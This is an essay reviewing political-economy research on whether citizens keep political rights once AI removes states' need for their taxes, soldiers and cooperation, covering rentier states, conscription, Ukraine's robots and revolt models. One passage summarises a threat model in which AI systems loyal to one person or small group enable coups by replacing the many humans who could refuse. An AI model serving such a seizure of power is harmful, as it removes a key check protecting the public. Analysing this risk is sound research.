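*A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) argues that taxpayers get better terms when they can move what the state wants to tax. The bargain therefore favours a merchant who can send silver abroad over a farmer whose land can't be moved. In Bates and Lien's model, particular groups within the private sector can gain control over policy.

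*No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (Boucoyannis, 2015) disputes this history. English kings ordered communities to send representatives to Parliament at their own expense, and could enforce the order because England was already the most centralised state in Europe. In France, local groups were strong enough to bargain hard over taxes, and no national system of representation took hold. On this account, Parliament became effective because the Crown could tax the nobility, which gave the most powerful people a reason to organise there and limit the king.

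Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining may explain why existing parliaments later extended rights to more people. Those are the rights that ordinary citizens could lose because of AI. The medieval evidence therefore weakens the claim that tax bargaining created representation, but it doesn't settle whether broad political rights would survive if governments no longer needed most people's taxes.

### Evidence that taxes lead people to demand more

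Heavy taxes seem to have radicalised politicians in revolutionary France. *Extractive Taxation and the French Revolution* (Giommoni and colleagues, 2026) finds that legislators from heavily taxed constituencies were more likely to demand institutional change and to vote for the king's execution in January 1793.

*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) reports a field experiment on what happens when a state begins to tax people who have never paid. In 2016 the provincial government of Kasaï Central, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, launched a property tax campaign in a random selection of the 356 neighbourhoods in the city of Kananga. Collectors there went door to door, registered owners, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for payment. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry to pay. The campaign raised the share of owners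 who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%.

People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a government town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the tax visits and found no sign that the effect was fading.

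Many of the comments at the meetings were attempts to bargain. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion in the neighbourhood, "so why should we pay?" In the taxed neighbourhoods, people who had registered but not paid were especially likely to take part, as you would expect if they were withholding payment until they got something in return. But some people who had already paid, and so had nothing left to withhold, also took part. The campaign also convinced residents that the government had more money and wasted less of it, which may have made the meetings seem more worthwhile.

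ICTD, a research centre on tax and development, says there is considerable evidence for such effects in developing countries. The evidence comes from surveys, case studies and laboratory games as well as this experiment. Weigel's results show that taxes lead people to ask for more, but not that the government gave them more. People have little bargaining power if officials can ignore their demands.

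### The rentier state and the quarrel over oil

A rentier state gets most of its money from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its people's work. In the example of the king, resistance would still cost him 60 a year, but if he gets 1,000 a year from oil, he can afford that loss and may prefer it to sharing power. He can also use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. They compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of slightly above $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014 and had each been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Omanis gained much better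 health care, but they couldn't vote the sultan out if he took it away.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East. Ross proposed three reasons: governments use oil money to keep taxes low and buy support, they spend it on security forces, and oil wealth fails to create the education and specialised jobs that help people press for democracy.

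Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing countries with one another can mislead. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil, so oil can't be the whole reason it isn't a democracy. A badly run autocracy may also depend on oil because it has driven out other industries. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in many of their tests greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

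Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), without Haber and Menaldo's assumption that the relationship between oil and democracy had stayed the same for two centuries. They accepted that oil may not have hindered democracy before the 1970s, but found that it had clearly done so since about 1980. They argue that this is because foreign companies took most of the profits until governments in developing countries seized control of their oil in the 1970s.

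A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti also followed countries over time and found that most became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power is therefore stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies.

The 1970s also matter for the comparison with AI because a government becomes a rentier only if it can capture the income. A country whose AI belongs to foreign companies would be more like an oil exporter of the 1950s, except that it would also lose taxes on its own workers' wages.

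### The intelligence curse

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine apply this reasoning to AI that can replace human workers. Their argument has five steps.

1. Governments and companies look after people who bring in money, through taxes or profits, or who can threaten their hold on power, by voting or rebelling.
2. AI that can do nearly all work would give governments and companies an income that doesn't depend on people.
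3. Money spent on education, wages or help for the unemployed would then earn them nothing back.
4. People without earnings would have little left to bargain with.
5. Governments and companies would therefore stop investing in people, unless strong institutions made them continue.

Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than the oil curse. Oil states still need some people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, and they have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI could do those jobs too, and it won't run out.

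Drago and Laine argue that the state would have no economic reason to pay for schools, even though most parents may still want human teachers. They are responding to the common argument that some jobs are safe because customers want a human to do them.

Suppose educating a child costs a state 1,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by 5,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back 1,500, a profit of 500. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to 2,000, the state gets back only 600 and no longer has a fiscal reason to pay for the child's education.

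| Situation | Gain in lifetime earnings | Tax rate | Extra tax | State's gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 5,000 | 30% | 1,500 | +500 |
| AI makes schooling less valuable | 2,000 | 30% | 600 | −400 |
| The same, with a higher tax rate | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 0 |
| AI makes schooling more valuable | 8,000 | 30% | 2,400 | +1,400 |

When the gain is 2,000, the schooling is still worth twice its cost. The child keeps 1,400 of the gain after tax, so a family that could afford the 1,000 would gain by paying for the schooling. A poor family that couldn't borrow the money would go without. The loss of the fiscal motive would therefore do the most harm to people who already have little bargaining power.

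*Practice Makes Perfect* found a smaller return to schooling in exposed occupations, but this is only weak evidence about which row of the table will apply. A government also has to decide how much to spend on schools long before it knows which row will apply, because a child who starts school in 2026 may still be working in the 2080s. If officials expect AI to replace most workers, they could cut school budgets before it does.

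Governments have had other reasons to build schools. Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) argues that they expanded mass schooling after outbreaks of violence to teach obedience. A state with that motive might keep its schools open even if it earned nothing from its people's work, so those schools would be little evidence that parents had bargaining power.

### Gradual disempowerment

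Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose influence without anyone deciding to abandon them. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't work without human labour and thought. Nobody has seen a society that could do without people, so it is easy to overlook how much the way these systems serve people depends on needing them.

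Competition could gradually remove a state's need for its people's taxes. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that relies on AI, and a state that does the same may fall behind its rivals. When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in another as a result. Companies that have grown rich from AI can pay to shape laws and public opinion, which makes them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could eventually be unable to get even what they need to survive. That outcome is much more speculative than their argument about taxes.

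According to the tax argument, governments that need revenue from people's work have a reason to help them become productive. As AI produces more of the economy's output, more revenue comes from AI and less from wages. The government then has less to gain from investing in its people and less to lose if they withdraw their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to weaken one of the main forces behind democracy, as it has in rentier states.

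Redistribution could weaken people's bargaining power further. Suppose a household earns 100 and pays 30 in tax. If it stops cooperating, the government loses 30. Then suppose AI has taken the household's jobs, and the government gives it 120 a year from taxes on AI companies. The household has 50 more to spend than before, but it has no tax to withhold, and the government can threaten to stop the payment. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that sharing AI's wealth this way would solve an economic problem by making people depend more on the state.

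### Whether AI would pay like oil

Oil is profitable partly because few places have deposits that are cheap to exploit. AI companies may find it harder to keep their profits because rivals can build similar models and customers can switch to open-weight ones. Suppose an AI service is worth 100 to a customer and costs 10 to run. A monopolist might charge 90, and a 25% tax on its profit of 80 would raise 20. If competition cuts the price to 12, the profit is 2 and the tax raises only 0.5. Most of the benefit then goes to customers, and the government can no longer fund itself by taxing a rich AI company's profits.

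Drago and Laine expect the leading AI companies to take a cut of nearly all economic activity, which would require competition to stay weak. But they also expect owners of land, energy, computers and robots to prosper, which could happen even if AI models were cheap.

Income can also shift from workers to owners when no firm has market power. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models such an economy, and in its main scenario wages rise by 2.8% and income from capital rises by 23%. Competition could therefore prevent a few AI companies from supplying most of a state's revenue, as oil does in some countries, but the tax base would still move away from work. Owners' income would be spread over more firms, which might make it harder for any one firm to dictate policy.

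### Voters, pensions and Norway

Fiscal motives can't explain all state spending. A government that raises pensions won't get the money back in future income tax, because most pensioners have stopped working. Politicians protect pensions largely because pensioners vote. Cash benefits, including pensions, came to 17.6% of value added (roughly, national income) in the European Union in 2023, according to Bastani and colleagues. Public services such as schools and hospitals accounted for 18.3%.

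"The Intelligence Curse" gives votes as one reason governments care about people, and Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect elections to continue but matter less, because a state that doesn't need its people's work would lose less by reducing their rights. The pensions that democracies pay to retired people can't settle this disagreement, because every democracy that pays them has also depended on its workers.

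Norway is the best evidence that a country can remain a democracy despite a large resource income. Oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, and its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. The economist Steinar Holden points out that Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, with little corruption, working courts and an active press. Drago and Laine reply that few states have institutions as good as Norway's, and that such institutions are hard to build, especially quickly.

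This reply is weaker for other long-established democracies, which Masi and Ricciuti's findings suggest would be fairly safe. But Norway is only a partial test of what AI might do, because about 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax. If AI replaced most of these workers, Norway would have to rely on its institutions alone.

### AI owners as the new taxpayers

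A state funded by taxes from AI companies would still have to bargain with its taxpayers, but there would be far fewer of them. Ten companies could agree on their demands more easily than ten million workers could. If one company paid a tenth of all taxes, its threat to leave would matter more than almost any citizen's. Bates and Lien's theory also implies that owners who could move their computing abroad would get better terms than those who had already built data centres.

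AI owners would probably want reliable courts, secure property and plenty of electricity. Ordinary people would benefit from some of this, but the owners would have little reason to ask for good schools. Boucoyannis argues that taxing the powerful gave them a reason to support Parliament, but the representatives of medieval towns and counties mostly approved what the king and nobles had agreed.

But the people who pay most of the taxes don't always control the state. *A predatory democracy?*, an essay on classical Athens, applies Levi's theory to a city where politicians had to satisfy a poor majority, but the rich also had bargaining power. A majority that can still vote could tax AI owners heavily, at least where the owners can't easily leave. However, poor Athenians also rowed the city's warships, so the vote wasn't their only source of power.

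### How much revenue still depends on work

Bastani and colleagues calculate that EU countries taxed labour income at 37.0% and capital income at 19.6% in 2023. Workers' pay was about 52% of value added. On these figures, taxes on labour came to about 19% of value added, taxes on capital to 9% and taxes on consumption to 16%. Labour therefore directly provided about 43% of the revenue from the three taxes, and indirectly provided much of the rest, because people pay consumption taxes out of their wages.

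In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by about 12%. Labour's share of revenue from the three taxes falls only from 43% to about 40%. European governments would still depend heavily on their workers after a change as large as the fall in labour's share of corporate income worldwide between 1975 and 2012. But under near-complete automation, if workers' pay fell to 10% of value added and tax rates stayed the same, labour would provide only about a tenth of this revenue.

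Bastani and colleagues mainly use the model to find out whether automation would help governments balance their budgets. The answer depends on how much governments spend on public services as the economy grows, and on who owns the additional machines. The table gives the change in the deficit, in percentage points of value added.

| Who owns the additional machines | Public services grow with demand | Public services stay the same |
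| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Foreigners, who pay tax on the income in their own country | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners, who pay tax on it where the machines are | +0.8 | +0.2 |

When residents own the machines, tax revenue grows, but more slowly than the economy, because a larger share of income goes to capital, which governments tax less than labour. If people want better schools and hospitals as they get richer, the deficit grows. Services could grow by 7.3% without widening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. Automating public services faster doesn't solve the problem, because it moves more income from labour to capital. Much higher taxes on AI profits could help, and so could letting pensions and benefits grow more slowly than the economy.

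The worst result in the table is for countries whose machines belong to foreigners who pay taxes elsewhere. These countries would lose revenue without gaining a new source, so they wouldn't become rentier states. The government would want its people's taxes as much as ever, but the people would receive a smaller share of the economy's income for it to tax.

These results depend on assumptions that may not hold. The model assumes that everyone stays employed and that firms can get as much capital as they want at a fixed price. If the amount of capital can't grow, wages fall by 9 to 10% instead of rising. Higher unemployment would reduce tax revenue and increase spending on benefits. The model also takes government policy as given, so it can't show whether governments would lose interest in their people.

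### Whether any state has changed yet

No state yet lives mainly on income from AI. Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil provided about 75% in Saudi Arabia. They think the "intelligence curse" will be taking hold when rich countries' revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of Congo.

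Ireland has already moved some way toward not needing its people's taxes, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Corporate tax provides more than a fifth of its tax revenue, mostly from foreign multinationals, some of whose profits come from work done in other countries. Ireland still pays for schools, which is mildly reassuring evidence that a state can depend less on its people's taxes and still invest in them. But Irish voters still have jobs and pay most of the other taxes, and multinationals come to Ireland partly for its educated workers.

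A government might cut school spending because it no longer needed educated workers, or because automation had left it short of money, as in Bastani and colleagues' model, so cuts alone would be a poor warning. The intelligence curse would be the better explanation if the government had plenty of money from AI and still cut what it spent on each child. Revenue figures alone would also be a poor warning, because a democracy could tax AI companies heavily and spend the money on its people.

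## When a state no longer needs its people as soldiers

Soldiers have two kinds of power over a government. A state at war needs many people to fight well, and may have to offer them something in return. A ruler who wants to use force at home needs soldiers and police to obey, and they can refuse. An army that needs fewer people has less reason to reward them, and an army of machines may be unable to refuse an order. Both changes matter most to people without money, because a poor person's service can be worth as much to an army as a rich person's.

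### How military service won votes and taxes on the rich

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski used the term "military participation ratio" for the share of a population that takes part in war. He argued that societies tend to become more equal as this ratio rises. His examples include the Roman Republic and the warring kingdoms of ancient China, though the Chinese kingdoms rewarded soldiers with land and rank rather than votes.

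*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni 2008) explains why an elite might give soldiers the vote instead of money. A government can force men into a mass army, but it can't easily tell how hard each one fights. So it has to promise them a reward, and they have to believe it will keep that promise after the war.

Suppose the elite would lose 100 if defeated, and soldiers will fight hard only for benefits that cost the elite 2 a year. Just after a war, the chance of another might be 10% a year. If the elite stopped paying, the soldiers wouldn't fight next time. The elite would lose an average of 10 a year by stopping, so it keeps paying. Once the yearly chance of war has fallen to 1%, the elite loses an average of only 1 a year by stopping and saves 2. Soldiers can foresee this, so the promise of benefits won't make them fight.

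A vote is harder to take back because the new voters help set taxes. If the vote also costs the elite 2 a year, it costs them 40 over 20 years, much less than losing the war would.

| Cost of defeat to the elite | Average yearly cost of breaking its promise in a settled peace | What the elite offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | Nothing, because the vote costs more than defeat |
| 100 | 1 | The vote |
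| 300 | 3 | Benefits, which soldiers trust it to keep paying |
| 100, but machines would win four wars in five without the soldiers | 0.2 | Nothing, because the soldiers' effort is worth only 20 |

Democracy is therefore most likely when the foreign threat is moderate. Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Prussia, and later Germany, built a welfare state without democratising. They limit the theory to mass armies, so it doesn't predict that professional soldiers will win the vote for anyone.

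*Democracy and International Conflict* (2016) gives a different reason for elites to share power in wartime. Poorer citizens pay less of the tax that buys weapons, so they are more willing to vote for military spending, and a country that lets them decide becomes a more formidable opponent. A state with a robot army could still have this motive, since robots cost money too. The evidence is case studies of Britain, France and the United States.

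Soldiers have also won money. The first large American public pension system supported Civil War veterans and their families, and the GI Bill gave benefits to veterans of the Second World War. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that governments raised taxes on the rich during the two world wars because it seemed fair for the rich to pay more when poor men were being conscripted. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. It fell in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq with a volunteer army. That contrast fits their argument, although the world wars also cost far more.

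### Conscription and the vote

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested whether conscription made governments more likely to extend the vote. They used 1,371 observations from 1817 onwards, each covering one country in one year, from countries where some men still could not vote. Poorer men gained the vote on 47 occasions in these data. The researchers controlled for income, growth, urbanisation, rural inequality and dependence on oil and minerals.

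| | Yearly chance of extending the vote in peace | Yearly chance in war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

If these chances held throughout a four-year war, a country with conscripts would have about a 40% chance of extending the vote, compared with 6% for a country without them. Only the 11.9% figure differs clearly from the others, so men seem to have gained little from conscription until they were at risk of dying.

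Governments might have extended the vote as a reward for service, or because they feared that armed men would turn on them. Fear should also have produced other democratic reforms, especially just after a war, when soldiers were coming home with no enemy left to fight. But Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy, even just after wars. Conscription also didn't make countries more likely to extend the vote to women alone. Since hardly any state in the data conscripted women, this supports the idea that governments were rewarding the people they sent to fight.

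The result rests on only 47 extensions, and something else about countries at war could still explain it. It is also better evidence about formal power than about control of the government. Ingesson and colleagues cite Bismarck, who gave all German men the vote when Germany unified in 1871, just after a war with France. Ticchi and Vindigni count Germany as a country that did not democratise. Both descriptions are fair, because German men could elect a parliament but the emperor still chose the chancellor.

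### Service without reward

A state can need people's help and still give them little for it. Ticchi and Vindigni interpret women's suffrage as a return for taking over the factory jobs of men at the front in wartime. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property requirement, and Ingesson and colleagues consider women's part in the war effort the main reason. But many of the women who made shells were under 30, so the law left them out. French women had also worked in war factories but did not get the vote until the 1940s.

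In 1917, when Canada badly needed troops and conscription was unpopular, it gave the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including nurses and Indigenous soldiers. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War, but the reforms of 1919 let only a small minority of Indians vote and left Britain in charge. About a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, but most Black people in the Deep South couldn't vote until 1965.

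These soldiers were useful to the state, but it could get their service without offering them the vote. An Indian villager who enlisted for the pay had few other ways to earn money, and the army could recruit someone else if he stayed at home. A Black American who refused the draft faced prison. In the Nash formula's terms, these soldiers had a poor fallback and the government had a good one. Acting together might have given them more leverage, but armies punish soldiers who organise.

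### Soldiers who refuse orders

In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, fired on demonstrators. The next day men from one of the regiments involved mutinied. Other regiments joined them, and the tsar abdicated within a week.

Refusal doesn't always stop a crackdown. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government replaced him and sent soldiers who were willing to shoot. It is also hard to predict who will refuse. At Amritsar in 1919, soldiers of Britain's Indian Army obeyed an order to fire on an unarmed crowd and killed hundreds. At Peshawar in 1930, soldiers of the same army refused to act against another crowd, although they were mostly Hindu and the crowd was mostly Muslim.

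The more units a ruler needs, the greater the risk that one will refuse. If an order requires ten units and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is only 35%. In practice units watch one another, so a single mutiny can spread, as it did in Petrograd, and seeing others obey can discourage a unit from refusing.

Rulers try to choose forces that will obey. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay posted on an online forum, mentions the old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control. The political scientist Eva Bellin compared how Arab armies responded to the uprisings of 2011 and found that armies whose officers had careers and interests separate from the ruler's were more willing to abandon him, while those tied to him by family or sect tended to fight for him. The Syrian army, which had many officers from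 President Assad's Alawite minority, mostly stayed loyal.

Conscripts may be a weaker safeguard than people assume. Ingesson and colleagues found no evidence that conscription protects democracies from coups. French conscripts helped defeat a coup attempt against Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s by refusing to obey their superiors, but conscripts took part in Chile's successful coup in 1973. Ingesson and colleagues think officers' attitudes matter more, because conscripts struggle to coordinate a refusal. A small professional army can therefore restrain a ruler if its officers are willing to refuse orders.

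### Forces that cannot refuse

In *Democracy and Robots*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that military automation threatens democracy by making repression cheaper. In the earlier tax example, the king spent 60 of the 100 he collected each year on overcoming resistance. If machines cut that cost to 15, his subjects' cooperation would be worth only 15 to him, and he would refuse any concession that cost more.

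Gartzke makes an exception for knowledge work because he thinks governments can't extract it by force. A guard can make someone dig, but can't easily tell whether an engineer is holding back a good idea. This protects people only while the economy needs their ideas, so AI that could do the engineer's job would weaken that protection too.

Even when force costs less, a ruler still depends on the people who apply it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence. People who seized power in the past needed help from many others, any of whom could refuse or warn someone. If AI systems did that work and were loyal to one person or a small group, far fewer people would have a chance to object.

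Designers could make machines reject unlawful orders. That would restore some of the check that human soldiers provide, and might make it more reliable, because a machine has no family for a ruler to threaten. But somebody decides what the machine will refuse, and may be able to change it later. The engineers who built a weapon two years earlier also have no part in the decision to use it, so they can't change their minds when they see the crowd, as soldiers can.

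One reply to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* objects that winning a battle is easier than governing a hostile population. Insurgents can sabotage mines, power lines and the robots themselves, so the writer thinks no practical number of robots could make up for a lack of legitimacy unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel the population. Another writer answers that a ruler who wants only minerals and robot factories might not need most people's cooperation.

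The objection is strong for a modern economy in which millions of people still work. It would be weaker after near-complete automation, because the ruler would have much less output to lose. The ruler's willingness to kill would then matter more, and human soldiers have sometimes limited killing by refusing to carry it out.

### Ukraine's shortage of soldiers

Ukraine uses drones and robots heavily but is still desperately short of people. Its armed forces have about 1 million members out of a population of 39 million, a military participation ratio of about 2.6%. Some units are at half strength, according to ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026), and commanders don't have enough soldiers to take full advantage of their drones. According to Farrell's *Ukraine must mobilize at least 30,000 people per month, Budanov says* (2026), Kyrylo Budanov, the head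 of the president's office, said in August that the country had to mobilise at least 30,000 people a month, which is 360,000 a year.

Machines have taken over some of the most dangerous work. Ukrainian ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). Even in the units that use robots most, only about one in 20 robot tasks is combat, according to *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (Farr, 2026).

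The robots also wear out fast. Near Kupiansk, they now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, according to *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026). If robots everywhere lasted only that long, August's missions would have used up between 6,000 and 8,000 of them.

Some attacks have been carried out without any soldiers on the battlefield. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade captured Russian positions near Lyptsi in December 2024 using only remotely operated machines. But Russian drones stopped a later attack by 28 armed robots, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026).

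Machines let fewer people defend more ground. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, reports that in some sectors no more than 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Each remaining soldier there is probably more valuable than before, just as a worker can be when AI makes them more productive but cannot replace them.

This shortage has brought Ukrainian soldiers better terms. In June 2026 the defence ministry offered infantry higher pay and fixed terms of service. The new contracts guarantee soldiers six months away from duty after completing their term, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine's army reforms aim to tackle chronic manpower shortage and exhaustion* (2026). The government was responding partly to people who had already withheld their service. In March the defence minister said about 2 million men were evading the draft, and another 200,000 soldiers had deserted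 or left their units without permission.

The government has also used coercion. Deserters can face up to 12 years in prison, and recruiters stop men on streets and trains. The shortage of soldiers helps people who can hide or leave the country more than others, because they have a better alternative to serving. If robots could hold the front line by themselves, the government would have less reason to use force against draft dodgers, but also less reason to offer soldiers better terms. Fewer people would die, which is a great benefit even if the survivors have less bargaining power.

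### Democracies with volunteer armies

Democracies have managed without conscription for decades. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and the survival of democracies. This is the best evidence that people can keep their political rights after the state stops needing most of them as soldiers.

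Volunteer armies only partly show what happens when a state no longer needs its people as soldiers, though. The United States still has about 1.3 million people on active duty, roughly 0.4% of its population, and they can disobey an unlawful order or decline to re-enlist. Its government also depends on taxes from people's work. No democracy has yet had an army that needed almost no people, let alone an economy that didn't need them either.

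Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews theories of why democracy arose and lasted, and concludes that the automation of work and rising inequality threaten it most, with military automation contributing. That ranking is plausible for established democracies, where people's work and taxes give them leverage every year, while a mass war may not come for generations.

Citizens may lose influence over wars before they lose any rights. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (2026) argues that volunteer forces have already distanced voters from combat, and that autonomous weapons would complete the separation. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) expects governments to use force more often if they no longer have to win political support for risking soldiers' lives. He also expects enemies who can't hurt a robot army to attack civilians instead. People at home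 would then bear more of the danger of war but have no military service to withhold in protest.

### Cheap drones in weaker hands

Automation can also help the weaker side. *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* points out that a $3,000 commercial drone with a 3D-printed explosive can disable a tank, which lets smaller countries and non-state forces resist opponents with much bigger budgets. A state fighting such forces might need many skilled drone pilots and have to treat them well. One reply to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes this as possible and contrasts it with a future in which a few AI executives and their engineers control the decisive weapons.

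History gives little reason to expect cheap weapons to bring democracy by themselves. According to another reply, longbows, pikes and guns had clearly ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, long before most Europeans could vote. Von Knebel finds little correlation between democracy and how heavily citizens are armed. Libya had 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, yet the rebels who overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 needed NATO's air power.

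A drone is more useful than a rifle against an army, but its owner depends on imported parts and on signals that a government can jam. People who acquire drones may also use them against neighbours who have none. An armed faction that gains more power over a state doesn't necessarily share it with farmers or shopkeepers.

### Companies that armies depend on

The companies that build and run automated forces gain some of the leverage that soldiers lose. Severini describes a dispute between SpaceX and the Pentagon during the Iran war over the subscription needed to control unmanned munitions. Each drone ended up costing twice as much. A supplier has the most leverage once a war has started, because switching systems then could get people killed as well as cost money.

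The companies' staff have some leverage too. In 2018 Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after employees protested. But the programme continued because the government could turn to other suppliers, and it grew from $70 million to $1.5 billion, of which Palantir received nearly $800 million. The employees would have had much more power if engineers at all the possible suppliers had refused to do the work.

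Severini thinks the government can't end its dependence by nationalising an AI company, because much of the company's value comes from its staff's ability to innovate, and they could leave. Skilled engineers therefore have leverage that conscripts lacked, since a state can force people to fight more easily than it can force them to invent. AI that could do the engineers' research would reduce that leverage as well.

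Even while it lasts, this power belongs to relatively few people. Severini compares them with the military elites of medieval Europe and Japan, where rulers had to satisfy a small group of expensive fighters instead of the population. AI companies may resist a government over the use of autonomous weapons, as Anthropic has in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, and the public may benefit when they do. But a company can also settle such a dispute in exchange for a better price, and people who are neither its customers nor its staff have little say in what it demands.

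## Protest, revolt and surveillance

People with no taxes or military service to withhold can still threaten to overthrow their government. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that this threat was the main reason Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer people the vote. AI could weaken the threat by making protesters easier to find, or strengthen it by helping them organise. It could also change how much people would gain from a successful revolt.

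### When a revolt would pay

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. If the majority revolts, it takes over the economy but destroys part of it. The elite would lose everything in a revolt, so it concedes just enough that the majority would not gain by revolting.

Suppose output is 100 a year and citizens earn 30 of it. Let μ be the share of output that a revolt would cost them. (Acemoglu and Robinson use the same letter for the share that survives.) Citizens would have the rest after a revolt, so the elite has to offer

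concession = (1 − μ) × output − citizens' earnings,

or nothing if the result is negative. When μ is 0.5, a revolt is worth 50 and the elite concedes 20. Revolt is the citizens' fallback here, and the concession only matches it. The elite keeps the whole surplus, which is the 50 that a revolt would have destroyed.

AI policing increases the losses from revolt, so the elite concedes less. If it raises μ to 0.65, the elite concedes 5, and at 0.7 it concedes nothing. Automation increases the concession. If it doubles output to 200 and cuts citizens' earnings to 20, a revolt at μ = 0.5 is worth 100, and the concession rises to 80.

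| Share of output lost in a revolt (μ) | Concession before automation | Concession after automation | Citizens' total income before | Citizens' total income after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.65 | 5 | 50 | 35 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 |

Automation thus raises the stakes of revolt, and surveillance makes it less likely to succeed. If citizens start with 50 and both changes happen, they end up richer as long as μ stays below 0.75. At μ = 0.7 they have 60, but their share of output has fallen from half to 30%. At μ = 0.9 they have less than they earned before automation.

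The example assumes that rebels can seize whatever the fighting doesn't destroy. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that some wealth, such as people's skills, is harder to take than land. AI could also be hard to take. If a country's AI runs in data centres abroad, or its owners can switch it off remotely, rebels gain little by capturing the capital city, and μ is close to 1 even without any action by the police.

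### Why a promise is not enough

An elite might give people the vote rather than money because the threat of revolt comes and goes. Suppose citizens value next year's income at 90% of this year's, and a revolt would raise their income by 20 a year, which is worth 200 in total. If they could revolt in any year, a payment of 20 every year would match that. But if they can revolt only about one year in ten, the elite will pay only in those years. Each payment would then have to be about 105 to match a revolt, which is more than the elite's whole income of 70.

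Like soldiers, citizens have little reason to trust the elite's promise to keep paying once the danger has passed. Giving citizens the vote solves this commitment problem, as it did for soldiers. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* points out that the problem arises only when the elite can't hand over enough up front.

Concessions to protesters can lapse quickly, as happened in Kenya. In June 2024 President Ruto withdrew a tax bill the day after protesters broke into parliament. By December he had signed a law that brought back some of the same measures.

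Well-organised citizens may be less likely to win the vote. If they could revolt in nine years out of ten, payments of about 22 would satisfy them, and they could trust the elite to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the 19th century, built a welfare state. Ticchi and Vindigni instead point to a constant threat of war, but the logic is the same.

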